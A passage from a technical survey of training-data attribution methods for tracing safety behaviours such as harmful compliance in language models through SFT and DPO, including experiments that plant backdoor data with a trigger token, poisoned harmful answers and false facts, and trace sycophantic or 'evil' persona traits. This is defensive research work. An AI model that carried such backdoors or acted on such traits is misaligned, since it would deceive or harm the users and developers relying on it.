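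When Wang and colleagues used the method on GPT-2 and the Pile, a large public text collection, general text contributed most early in training, whatever the target, and text related to the target contributed most later. The method rated about 16% of the corpus as harmful to the model's performance, and training went faster without it. That result supports using the method to find bad data, but the credits have the same limitation as TracIn's. Each step's calculation starts from the checkpoint the actual run had reached, so it leaves out how removing an example would have changed all later steps.

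### SOURCE: segments instead of steps

Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE to account for the effect of later steps without storing every step. They divide the run into a few segments and assume that the average gradient and the average Hessian stay constant within each segment. A segment can be a whole training stage.

For an example from the first of two stages, the estimated effect of removal is

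$$\frac{1}{N_1}\,\nabla f^\top\, \underbrace{\exp(-\bar\eta_2 K_2 \bar H_2)}_{\text{what stage 2 preserves}}\; \underbrace{\big(I - \exp(-\bar\eta_1 K_1 \bar H_1)\big)\bar H_1^{-1}\,\bar g_1}_{\text{effect at the end of stage 1}}$$

$N_1$ is the number of examples in stage 1, and $\bar g_1$ is the example's average gradient during that stage. For each stage, $K$ is the number of steps, $\bar\eta$ is the average learning rate, and $\bar H$ is the average Hessian. The exponential replaces a product of nearly identical factors.

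The table shows the formula's effect in different directions for stages of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The last column repeats the weights of an influence function with damping of 0.1.

| Curvature | Share of an earlier effect that survives a stage | Weight of a gradient from within the stage | Weight with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 6.3 | 5 |
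| 0.001 | 99% | 9.95 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 |

The last two columns are close, so SOURCE with a single segment behaves much like a damped influence function. SOURCE also explains damping, because a damping constant of about $1/(\bar\eta K)$ accounts for the limited time that training had to move in flat directions. For staged training, SOURCE adds the column for survival.

In the refuse-then-comply example, SOURCE gives −0.015 for a refuse step and +0.027 for a comply step when it averages gradients over every step of each stage. With only the checkpoint from the end of each stage, the estimates shrink to −0.008 and +0.014. Both versions rank the steps correctly, which matters because released models often come with few checkpoints besides those from the ends of stages.

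Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on two image datasets, training networks in two stages on each. One dataset was handwritten digits rotated by five different angles, with four angles in the first stage and the fifth in the second. The other was PACS, which contains images from several distinct domains. Each method had to predict how removing groups of first-stage images would affect the final network's performance on second-stage images. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions and TRAK, which had to pool the two stages. Its scores from a single run typically beat the other methods' scores even when those were averaged over ten runs. It also did best on networks trained for only three passes through the data, where influence functions did worse than TracIn.

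These results concern groups. When Bae and colleagues removed a single example, the correlation with retraining dropped sharply for every method they tested.

### Data value embedding: backward from the last step

Data value embedding, the method that Wang, Song and colleagues propose, keeps the individual steps but compresses the gradients. During training, it saves a short random projection of each example's gradient, written $g_s(z)$ for example $z$ at step $s$. After training, it works backward from the last step:

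$$e_s(z) = \eta_s\big(g_s(z) - M_s\, g_s(z)\big), \qquad M_{s-1} = M_s + \sum_{z \in B_s} e_s(z)\, g_s(z)^\top$$

The matrix $M$ starts at zero and accumulates the effect of later training. The example's embedding, $e_s(z)$, approximates how the final parameters would change if the model had skipped the example at step $s$. Its dot product with $\nabla f$ at the final checkpoint gives the attribution score. A researcher can therefore choose new target behaviors after training and quickly compute scores for them. The recursion approximates each Hessian with products of the batch's gradients.

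The formula also accounts for later data that teaches the same thing as an earlier example. If many later examples have gradients similar to $g_s(z)$, then $M_s\, g_s(z)$ is large and cancels most of $g_s(z)$.

For Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model trained on 1% of the Pile, the embeddings took 171 GB, about the same as the stored vectors of an efficient influence-function method. Computing them was about 16 times as fast, because the method does not have to recompute every gradient at the final checkpoint. Influence on the model's final validation loss, adjusted for the learning rate, went through three periods:

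- A very short period of high influence came at the start, while the loss was falling rapidly. Gradients were so large that these batches kept much of their influence despite everything that followed.
- A long period of low influence followed. Later batches resembled these ones and made them largely redundant.
- Influence then rose gradually until the end, because less and less training remained to replace what the model had just learned.

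Wang and colleagues tested whether these periods matter by choosing training batches that resembled the validation data. Choosing batches only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout. Choosing them only in the initial period, less than 4% of the run, still gave about half the benefit. The experiment supports the idea that early and late data matter most for general language modeling. But a particular safety behavior could depend on examples from the middle of the run, and an average over whole batches would not reveal that dependence.

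### Errors from Adam and long runs

The derivation above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers keep running averages of past gradients and their squares, and use them to compute each parameter's update. Removing an example changes these averages, which alters the direction and size of later updates even apart from the effect of the changed parameters.

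Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy. They derived a version of the backward calculation for AdamW and compared it with the ordinary one. To find the actual effects, they removed single examples from single steps and repeated the rest of the run. The figures are rank correlations with those effects.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
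|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimizer roughly doubled most of the correlations, but the one for Llama at the higher learning rate is still weak. The remaining error comes mainly from treating each update as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example, so scores are more reliable for examples near the end of a stage than for early ones.

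Deng and colleagues also used the scores to select training data, looking ahead only a few steps instead of to the end of the run. This often worked as well as the full calculation or better. But a short look-ahead gives little evidence of whether an SFT example's effect survives DPO, which a trace needs to establish. In-Run Data Shapley has the same mismatch with Adam, which *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses.

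### MAGIC: replaying the run backward

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid most of these approximations. They give every training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and calculate exactly how the final behavior responds to a small change in that weight. Their algorithm starts with the gradient of $f$ at the final parameters and goes backward through training one step at a time, including the state of the optimizer. At step $t$ it records the part of the response that passes through that update, $\beta_{t,i}$. The score is the sum:

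$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta_{t,i}$$

A positive score here means the example increases the behavior, so the predicted effect of deleting it is the negative of the score. In the refuse-then-comply example, MAGIC's predictions equal the actual changes.

The algorithm stores a small number of training states and recomputes the ones between them as needed. In practice, the whole calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once.

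When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on three instruction datasets, training only a small set of added parameters, and predicted its loss on exam questions. With 1% of the data removed at random, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC was less accurate when they removed more of the data, because its score is still a linear estimate.

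These correlations are not directly comparable with those for SOURCE. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters, the data order and all other randomness, so retraining differs from the original run only in the missing data. Bae and colleagues instead predict an average over random runs. A developer who deletes data and retrains with a new random order should expect a correlation below 0.97, unless the scores are averaged over several runs.

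MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight only slightly changes the gradient with respect to the weights. Many standard training setups do not meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand often fixed this, but MAGIC then cannot score the data from those steps.

Each target needs its own backward replay, so explaining hundreds of separate answers takes a lot of compute. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate the scores for 500 predictions with fewer replays. For a 92-million-parameter language model, the scores' correlation with retraining results was 0.995 with one replay per prediction, 0.55 with 100 replays in total and 0.39 with 50.

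A safety trace may not need this shortcut. As Chen and colleagues note, one replay can measure any weighted combination of predictions. The average log-probability gap between refusing and complying over 300 harmful prompts is a single number, so it needs only one replay. A replay costs three to five times as much as training, so replaying the preference stage of OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model would cost roughly $7,000 to $12,000, if the method works at that scale. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to another field, imitation learning, to estimate how each demonstration affects performance in a target setting.

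### When opposite effects cancel

Adding up scores over a run can give a score near zero to an example that played a large role in training if its effects change sign, as dog's effects on cat did in the earlier experiment.

The sum is still the right quantity for predicting the effect of removal. If training on an example raised the final refusal rate by 3 points through one step and lowered it by 3 points through another, deleting the example from both steps would leave the rate about where it was. MAGIC's score is an exact derivative because it includes both terms. But the total doesn't show when each effect occurred. If an example raised refusal through SFT and lowered it through DPO, a developer could get a large change by deleting it from only one of the two stages. To predict that change, the developer can keep a separate term for each step or stage and add only the terms for those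 where the example would be deleted.

The reply works only if each term measures an effect on the final model. TracIn's terms measure immediate changes, so their sum can be misleading. Suppose a single document supplied both the last refuse step and the sixth comply step in the one-parameter example. The refuse step raised the parameter by 0.0387 and the comply step lowered it by 0.0385, so TracIn's total is almost zero. Deleting the document from both steps would raise the final value by 0.010. The unrolled terms for deleting the two steps, −0.0135 and +0.0252, add up to a predicted rise of 0.012.

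Scores from different examples can also cancel out. Matlin and colleagues warn that broad groups of documents can hide opposing effects, and that the sum of document scores does not equal the effect of removing the group. A dataset whose scores sum to nearly zero may therefore contain some examples that strongly promote refusal and others that strongly promote compliance.

Some papers use "cancellation effect" for a different problem. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) applies the term to weights that barely change during training because the gradients of different examples offset one another, but that can still dominate an influence score. The paper uses this effect to argue about which layers to include in the calculation, and *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) re-examines that argument. The argument doesn't affect whether to add up one example's effects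 over time.

### From image stages to SFT and DPO

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on a safety behavior across both SFT and DPO. The closest evidence comes from SOURCE, which has results across two stages but for images, and MAGIC, which has results for instruction tuning but only within one stage and for exam questions. Even the largest models in these tests are small by current standards.

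| Method | What to save | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | A few checkpoints and the learning rates | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | GPT-2, 120 million parameters |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Running totals, for a target chosen before training | Almost no extra training time for the first-order version | GPT-2 |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints | About six times that of EK-FAC influence functions | GPT-2, 120 million parameters |
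| Data value embedding | A compressed gradient for each example at each step | Less than that of influence functions | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters (in the tests by Deng and colleagues) |
| MAGIC | The exact data order and random seeds, plus a few training states at a time | Three to five training runs per target | Gemma, 2 billion parameters, with few of them trainable |

SOURCE and TracIn are the most practical methods for outsiders studying a released model, because they work from saved checkpoints and do not need the exact step at which the model saw each example. The other three methods generally require rerunning the training stage, so their scores describe the new run, which may differ from the one that produced the released model.

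DPO adds a complication that the image tests did not have. Its reference model is normally the SFT checkpoint, so removing an SFT example changes the reference as well as the starting point. If $d_{\text{SFT}}$ is the change in the parameters at the end of SFT, each DPO step follows

$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,d_t - \eta_t R_t\, d_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $R_t$ describes how the batch gradient responds to a change in the reference model. The standard formula lacks the last term. At the first DPO step, the model and its reference are identical with or without the SFT example, so every margin is zero in both runs. A formula that keeps the old reference would treat the altered model as if it had already moved away from it, and would predict that DPO pulls the model back. It would therefore tend to overstate how much of an SFT example's effect DPO erases.

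## Scores from internal activations and from language-model judges

Computing gradients for a whole preference dataset takes a lot of computation, even when they are compressed. A model has far fewer activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. A 7-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 per token at each layer. Several methods score training examples by comparing activations, and the simplest needs only one pass of the model over each text. A language model acting as a judge can also score the examples from their text alone.

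### The probe method for DPO

Goodfire's probe method starts from answers that changed during DPO. Take $M$ prompts that the SFT checkpoint answers in the old way, $y_{\text{old}}$, and the DPO checkpoint in a new way, $y_{\text{new}}$. Let $\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x,y)$ be the average activation over the tokens of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, at one chosen layer. The behavior vector is the average of new minus old:

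$$\mathbf{b} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x_j, y_{\text{new},j}) - \bar{\mathbf{a}}(x_j, y_{\text{old},j})\big]$$

Each preference pair has a datapoint vector, chosen minus rejected, and its score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \bar{\mathbf{a}}(x_i, y_{c,i}) - \bar{\mathbf{a}}(x_i, y_{r,i}), \qquad s_i = \frac{\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert}$$

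All activations come from the SFT checkpoint, including those for answers the DPO checkpoint generated. A positive score means the pair favors the new behavior over the old one, at least as the SFT model represents them.

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, one for complying and one for answer length. On the first of two prompts, the new answer has activations of (3, 1) and the old one (0, 1), a difference of (3, 0). On the second prompt, they are (2, 3) and (1, 1), a difference of (1, 2). The behavior vector is the average of the two differences, (2, 1). For a pair with a datapoint vector of (2, 0), the score is $4/(\sqrt{5}\times 2) = 0.89$.

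| Chosen answer compared with the rejected one | Datapoint vector | Score with $\mathbf{b}$ = (2, 1) | Score with $\mathbf{b}$ = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, same length | (2, 0) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Refuses, same length | (−2, 0) | −0.89 | −1.00 |
| Complies somewhat more, but shorter | (1, −1) | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Longer answer to a harmless question | (0, 3) | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Almost the same answer | (0.2, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.89 |

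With the first behavior vector, a harmless pair that only rewards length outranks a pair that rewards complying, because one of the new answers was also longer than the old one. Comparing new and old answers of equal length would give the vector (2, 0) and remove the error. Cosine similarity also ignores how much the two answers differ, a weakness shown in the last row.

When Goodfire compared random user prompts with random preference pairs from OLMo 2's training data, some of the resulting clusters reflected generic features, such as changes in formatting or longer greetings.

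Goodfire mainly studied OLMo 2 7B's tendency to comply with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the 150 that produced harmful output only from the DPO checkpoint and only with the formatting instruction. To choose a layer, they added the behavior vector to the SFT model's activations and measured the effect. At layer 20, this made the model comply with many harmful requests that had a formatting instruction but hardly changed its answers to those without one. Adding the vector can therefore produce the behavior, but this test doesn't show which training pairs moved the model in that direction.

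Scoring all 378,000 pairs with the probe took about 12 processor-hours ($30), while a version of LESS adapted to DPO took 128 ($320). The $30 excludes the search for suitable prompts, which involved generating and judging about 3.2 million answers. The adapted LESS also needed this search because it used the same 150 prompts. In retraining tests, removing the pairs ranked highest by the probe reduced the harmful behavior more than removing those ranked highest by LESS or a judge, except when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

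### Persona vectors

The probe method extends persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector represents a named trait, such as sycophancy or "evil", meaning a wish to harm or manipulate people. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the recipe:

1. Write instructions that bring out the trait and instructions that suppress it.
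2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction.
3. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that fail either test.
4. Average the activations over each group of answers and subtract the second average from the first, as Yang and colleagues did for their sycophancy direction.

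This method requires only one checkpoint, so developers can score a dataset before training on it. But they must name the trait in advance, whereas the behavior vector captures whatever changed between two checkpoints, including changes no one has named.

A persona vector also depends on the checkpoint it comes from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in OLMo 3 7B's pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, but the early vectors could still steer the finished Instruct model toward their traits. The effect of steering varied by training stage, and for "evil" and sycophancy it fell only after DPO.

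The same training example can therefore get different scores at different checkpoints. Because these directions exist long before post-training, a high score for a preference pair does not mean that the pair created the trait.

### Concept Influence

Ordinary influence functions trace the probability of particular texts, and often rank highly the training examples that merely share words with them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the influence function but change its target. They use the model's activation along a concept direction $\mathbf{v}$, such as a persona vector:

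$$f_{\mathbf{v}}(\theta) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}(x_{\text{test}};\theta), \qquad s_{\mathbf{v}}(z) = \nabla_\theta f_{\mathbf{v}}^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Under the sign convention used above for influence functions, a negative score means that the example strengthens the concept. The method still needs test prompts, a gradient for every training example and an estimate of the curvature.

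Two simplifications turn this into a much cheaper score. The first is to ignore curvature. Both gradients pass through the activations, so the chain rule gives

$$s_{\mathbf{v}}(z) \approx \mathbf{v}^\top M\,\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} L(z)$$

The matrix $M$ describes how an update made for the training example carries over to the activations on the test prompt. The second simplification replaces $M$ with the identity matrix, as if every update carried over completely. What remains is the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the activations. That push goes roughly from the model's own answer $y'$ toward the training answer $y$, so

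$$-s_{\mathbf{v}}(z) \;\propto\; \mathbf{v}\cdot\big[\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x,y) - \bar{\mathbf{a}}(x,y')\big] \quad\text{(approximately)}$$

This score is called Projection Difference and comes from the original work on persona vectors. Without the term for the model's own answer, it becomes $\mathbf{v}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter. The probe method uses the same form as Projection Difference, but replaces the model's own answer with the rejected answer and divides by the vectors' lengths.

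Vector Filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 training examples, Projection Difference took 142 seconds, and Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about as long as an ordinary influence function. At those speeds, scoring OLMo 3 7B Instruct's 2.15 million SFT prompts would take 34 hours with Vector Filter and 29 days with Concept Influence, not counting the curvature estimate.

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to math problems. They then removed the top-ranked examples, trained again and had a judge rate how "evil" or sycophantic the model was. Concept Influence generally worked better than ordinary influence functions. The simplified scores were competitive for opinions and medical advice, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely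 to find the wrong math solutions that made a model more "evil". Those solutions don't look evil, so their effect on the trait depends on how the update carries over to other prompts, which the second simplification ignores.

Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradients when the training data is far from the behavior, and probes when the two are close. They also used the scores to choose the safest examples from a public set of human-written conversations. A model trained on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole set (67 on a benchmark for multi-turn conversations). Its "evil" score was 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on the whole set.

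### Representation gradient tracing

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, combine activations with gradients. Their method, RepT, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at one layer instead of the parameters. Each example gets a signature with two parts:

$$\mathbf{h}(z) = \big[\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{last prompt token}}\,;\;\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} L_{\text{first answer token}}\,\big]$$

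The first part of an example's signature summarizes the prompt, and the second gives the change in activations that would make the answer more likely. The example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of a bad output. Li and colleagues choose the layer whose activations differ most from those of the previous layer.

They planted bad examples in instruction data, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on it, and counted how many of the 100 top-ranked examples were planted. The results below are for Llama 2 7B. Every backdoor prompt began with the trigger "TY", and in the false-fact examples, silver had the chemical symbol of sodium.

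| Planted data | Share of dataset | Influence function | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 5.6% | 42.5% | 99.6% |
| Backdoor | 5% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 99.9% |
| False facts | 10% | 34.7% | 17.7% | 93.9% |

On the backdoor data, the influence function did no better than chance. RepT was also faster. When Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, RepT took 22 minutes, LESS took 34 minutes, and the influence function took 20 hours. When they trained all of the model's parameters, RepT took 26 minutes and LESS took 140 hours.

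These tests suit RepT unusually well because the planted harmful examples and the harmful test prompts came from the same collection, and the backdoor trigger appeared in both the planted and test prompts. The activation at the end of the prompt may be enough to match the planted examples to the test prompts. Precision on planted data therefore measures how well a method recognizes a category of examples, and those examples may not all have contributed equally to the behavior.

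### Removing neutral tokens

Averaging activations or gradients over a whole text can hide the part that makes it unsafe. Unsafe texts also contain neutral tokens, such as common words and harmless facts, which add noise to the average. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) proposed attribution as an alternative to safety classifiers. A later version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, addresses this noise.

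Suppose a tenth of the tokens in an unsafe cooking text carry the harmful content, and the rest are about cooking. If harm, cooking and travel each have their own dimension, in that order, the text's average activation is (0.1, 0.9, 0).

| Training text | Average activation | Similarity, all tokens | Similarity, harmful tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, about travel | (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0.01 | 1 |
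| Safe, about cooking | (0, 1, 0) | 0.99 | none, as it has no harmful tokens |

When all tokens are counted, a harmless recipe can look like the closest match to an unsafe text. Denoised Representation Attribution compares training examples with a small set of unsafe target texts and reduces the effect of neutral tokens in both. In tests on filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias, it outperformed the best existing methods, most of which were safety classifiers.

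### Sparse features

A single direction mixes everything that distinguishes two groups of answers. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, can separate some of the parts. Applied to a preference pair, it gives

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \sum_k c_{ik}\,\mathbf{u}_k$$

where $\mathbf{u}_k$ is a feature, ideally one that people can name, and most of the $c_{ik}$ are zero. If the chosen answers are systematically longer, a feature for length should have mostly positive coefficients, so researchers can notice the confusion before they rank any pairs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Rajiv Movva and colleagues (2025) uses learned features to describe preference data in words. It takes its representations from an external embedding model, so the description concerns the data itself and would be the same for any model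 trained on it.

Kowal and colleagues grouped training examples using sparse features and added up the influence scores in each group. For a model's violent answer to a question about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories. Removing whole groups and retraining also changed the "evil" score more when the researchers chose the groups with Concept Influence.

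Features can also help when nobody knows what to look for. Kowal and colleagues compared features from before and after fine-tuning in a 33-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor, and kept the new ones. Using these as targets, they ranked the backdoor examples almost perfectly (0.946 out of 1) without any information about the trigger. The model was tiny and the planted behavior crude, so the result may not carry over to subtler changes in larger models.

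### Judge models

A judge model needs only the text of the training data and a description of the behavior. Goodfire had GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of both answers in each pair from 0 to 100, and ranked the pairs by the difference:

$$s_i = J(x_i, y_{c,i}) - J(x_i, y_{r,i})$$

Scoring the 378,000 pairs with the language-model judge cost about $500. The target behavior depended on formatting instructions, so the researchers also tried prompting the judge to consider how well each answer followed instructions. The resulting ranking worked no better in retraining.

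A judge does not need the trained model, so it is the easiest option for outsiders who have only the data. For the same reason, its scores do not reflect what the model already knew. A toxic pair gets the same score whether the model had learned to refuse such requests or had always complied with them. Judges are also limited to behaviors that someone can describe. Pan and colleagues similarly note that safety classifiers depend on categories fixed in advance and are expensive to train.

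### Safe examples that look unsafe

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on the same data. They planted fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe examples above the rest. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe answers to toxic prompts, such as refusals. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is a perfect ranking and chance is below 0.01.

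| Method | Without safe look-alikes | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Activation similarity was nearly perfect without the look-alikes. When they were added, it and the gradient methods ranked many refusals as unsafe, while the two classifiers were almost unaffected. OpenAI's moderation tool, also a classifier, did poorly, scoring below 0.3 both with and without the look-alikes.

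The harder version is closer to real post-training data, which contains many refusals of harmful requests. It is especially relevant to tracing harmful compliance, because a method that confuses refusals with compliance would lead developers to delete the data that teaches refusal.

The probe method is probably less prone to this error. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share, including the toxic topic. The sign of the score then depends on which answer is labeled as preferred. SFT examples have no rejected answer to subtract, although Projection Difference can subtract the model's own answer instead.

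### Why resemblance can beat a gradient

All the activation scores measure resemblance at one checkpoint, and only Concept Influence also estimates how a parameter update would change the behavior. In principle, gradients carry more information about the effect of training, but they still perform worse in many comparisons.

Answer length affects the size of an example's gradient, which is usually an average over the example's tokens. If the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the average over $n$ tokens shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A 4-token answer then has a gradient ten times as large as a 400-token answer. Li and colleagues measured this pattern. With a dot product, short answers can dominate the ranking regardless of their content, which helps explain why cosine similarity did better in Jiao and colleagues' tests.

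The approaches also differ in noise. An example's effect on the parameters is spread over billions of numbers, and each method must compress or approximate them. A behavior vector averages 150 differences in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Averaging tends to cancel out features specific to one prompt and keep features that all the new answers share, including the target behavior and, if the new answers are consistently longer, length.

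The probe method also suits the start of DPO, because the first step weights every preference pair equally and updates the SFT checkpoint, the same model whose activations the probe measures. If DPO mostly strengthens or weakens tendencies that the SFT model already has, the probe's direction may remain useful throughout the stage.

Finally, tests with planted data favor methods that measure resemblance, because the bad examples usually look like the bad outputs. The ranking of methods changed in benchmarks that removed easy matches. In another test, Jiao and colleagues replaced names to reduce the overlap in wording, then used each method to search for the source of a fact. On the smallest model, gradient cosine similarity found 49% of the sources in its top 50 results and activation similarity found 38%, but on Llama 3.1 8B both found 63%. Yu and colleagues note similar conflicts among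 earlier benchmarks, with plain keyword search beating gradient methods in some and losing to them in others.

The two kinds of score also often differ on individual examples. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions use the same gradients for the training data, but their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of Kowal and colleagues' four datasets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could exploit such differences by reporting only the method that supports a preferred claim. One way to narrow the gap is to train the representation for attribution. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* does this with an encoder called AirRep, because ordinary embeddings serve other purposes.

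### No account of order

In the refuse-then-comply example, a score along the direction from refusing to complying would be −1 for every refuse step and +1 for every comply step. These scores have the right signs but are equal in size, even though removing a comply step has almost twice the effect of removing a refuse step.

The probe method has the same limitation in real training, where shuffling the dataset would not change any of the scores. Recomputing the scores at several checkpoints during DPO would show how the model's representation of each pair changes, but not whether the pair's effect lasts.

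## Testing a trace by retraining

An attribution score is a prediction of how a model would behave if it were trained on different data. Researchers can test it by removing the top-ranked examples, retraining the model and measuring the target behavior. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they compare the result with.

### The protocol

A retraining check for one training stage has five steps:

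1. Choose how much data to remove before seeing any results, ideally trying two or three sizes. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed the top 10% and then the top 25% of about 25,000 SFT examples.
2. Remove the top-ranked examples, restart from the checkpoint saved before the stage and train with the original settings.
3. Repeat the run with several random seeds.
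4. Do the same for three other sets of equal size: random examples, the bottom-ranked examples, and the examples that a cheap text classifier or judge model picks out.
5. Measure general ability and over-refusal in every model, as well as the target behavior.

The main result is the difference between two averages over seeds:

$$\text{effect of the ranking} = \bar f_{\text{top removed}} - \bar f_{\text{random removed}}$$

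The random comparison is necessary because removing any data can weaken a behavior. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and 18.7% of its answers on a separate test were misaligned. Removing the half of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered this to 12.2%, and removing a random half lowered it to 13.9%. The ranking therefore accounts for less than 2 percentage points of the drop. If the top-ranked examples are unusually long, the random set should also match their total number of tokens.

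Removing the bottom-ranked examples should move the behavior in the opposite direction from removing the top-ranked ones. If both removals lower the refusal rate, the method may be finding examples that strongly affect training without identifying the direction of their effect. Comparing the scores with the classifier shows whether they were worth the extra compute. In the financial advice test, removing the half of the examples that a judge model picked lowered the misalignment rate to zero.

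A removal can also appear to succeed because it damaged the model. One of Rosser and Lee's removals greatly reduced how often a model brought up ethical frameworks, but that model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the starting checkpoint on every other behavior too. Over-refusal also needs checking, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful completion rate of zero.

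The number of seeds limits how small an effect the check can detect. Suppose the refusal rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With $n$ runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

$$3\sqrt{2/n}$$

The standard error of the difference is 4.2 points with one run each and 1.9 points with five, so even five runs each would reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the noise by keeping the data order fixed and drawing several random sets for comparison. Because the order was fixed, the results are specific to it.

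Testing the full dataset and the four removals with five seeds each takes 25 runs. For the preference stage of OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model, that would cost about $57,500.

Removing examples may not reveal a real cause if other examples teach the same thing. It is therefore also useful to add the top-ranked examples to data that does not produce the behavior, as Rosser and Lee did for refusal.

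### The linear datamodeling score

A retraining check tests only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK, tests the scores across the whole dataset. Researchers remove many random sets $R_1, \dots, R_M$, often half of the data each time, and retrain without each one. They then compare the order of the predicted effects with the order of the actual results:

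$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{z \in R_j} s(z)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta(D \setminus R_j))\big]\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

Here $s(z)$ is the predicted effect of removing example $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over retraining runs with different seeds. The Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are opposite. Without ties, it is

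$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of set $j$. The example below uses invented changes in a refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Removed set | Sum of scores | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | −8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −9 | −10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −5 | −4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
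| 5 | −1 | −2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

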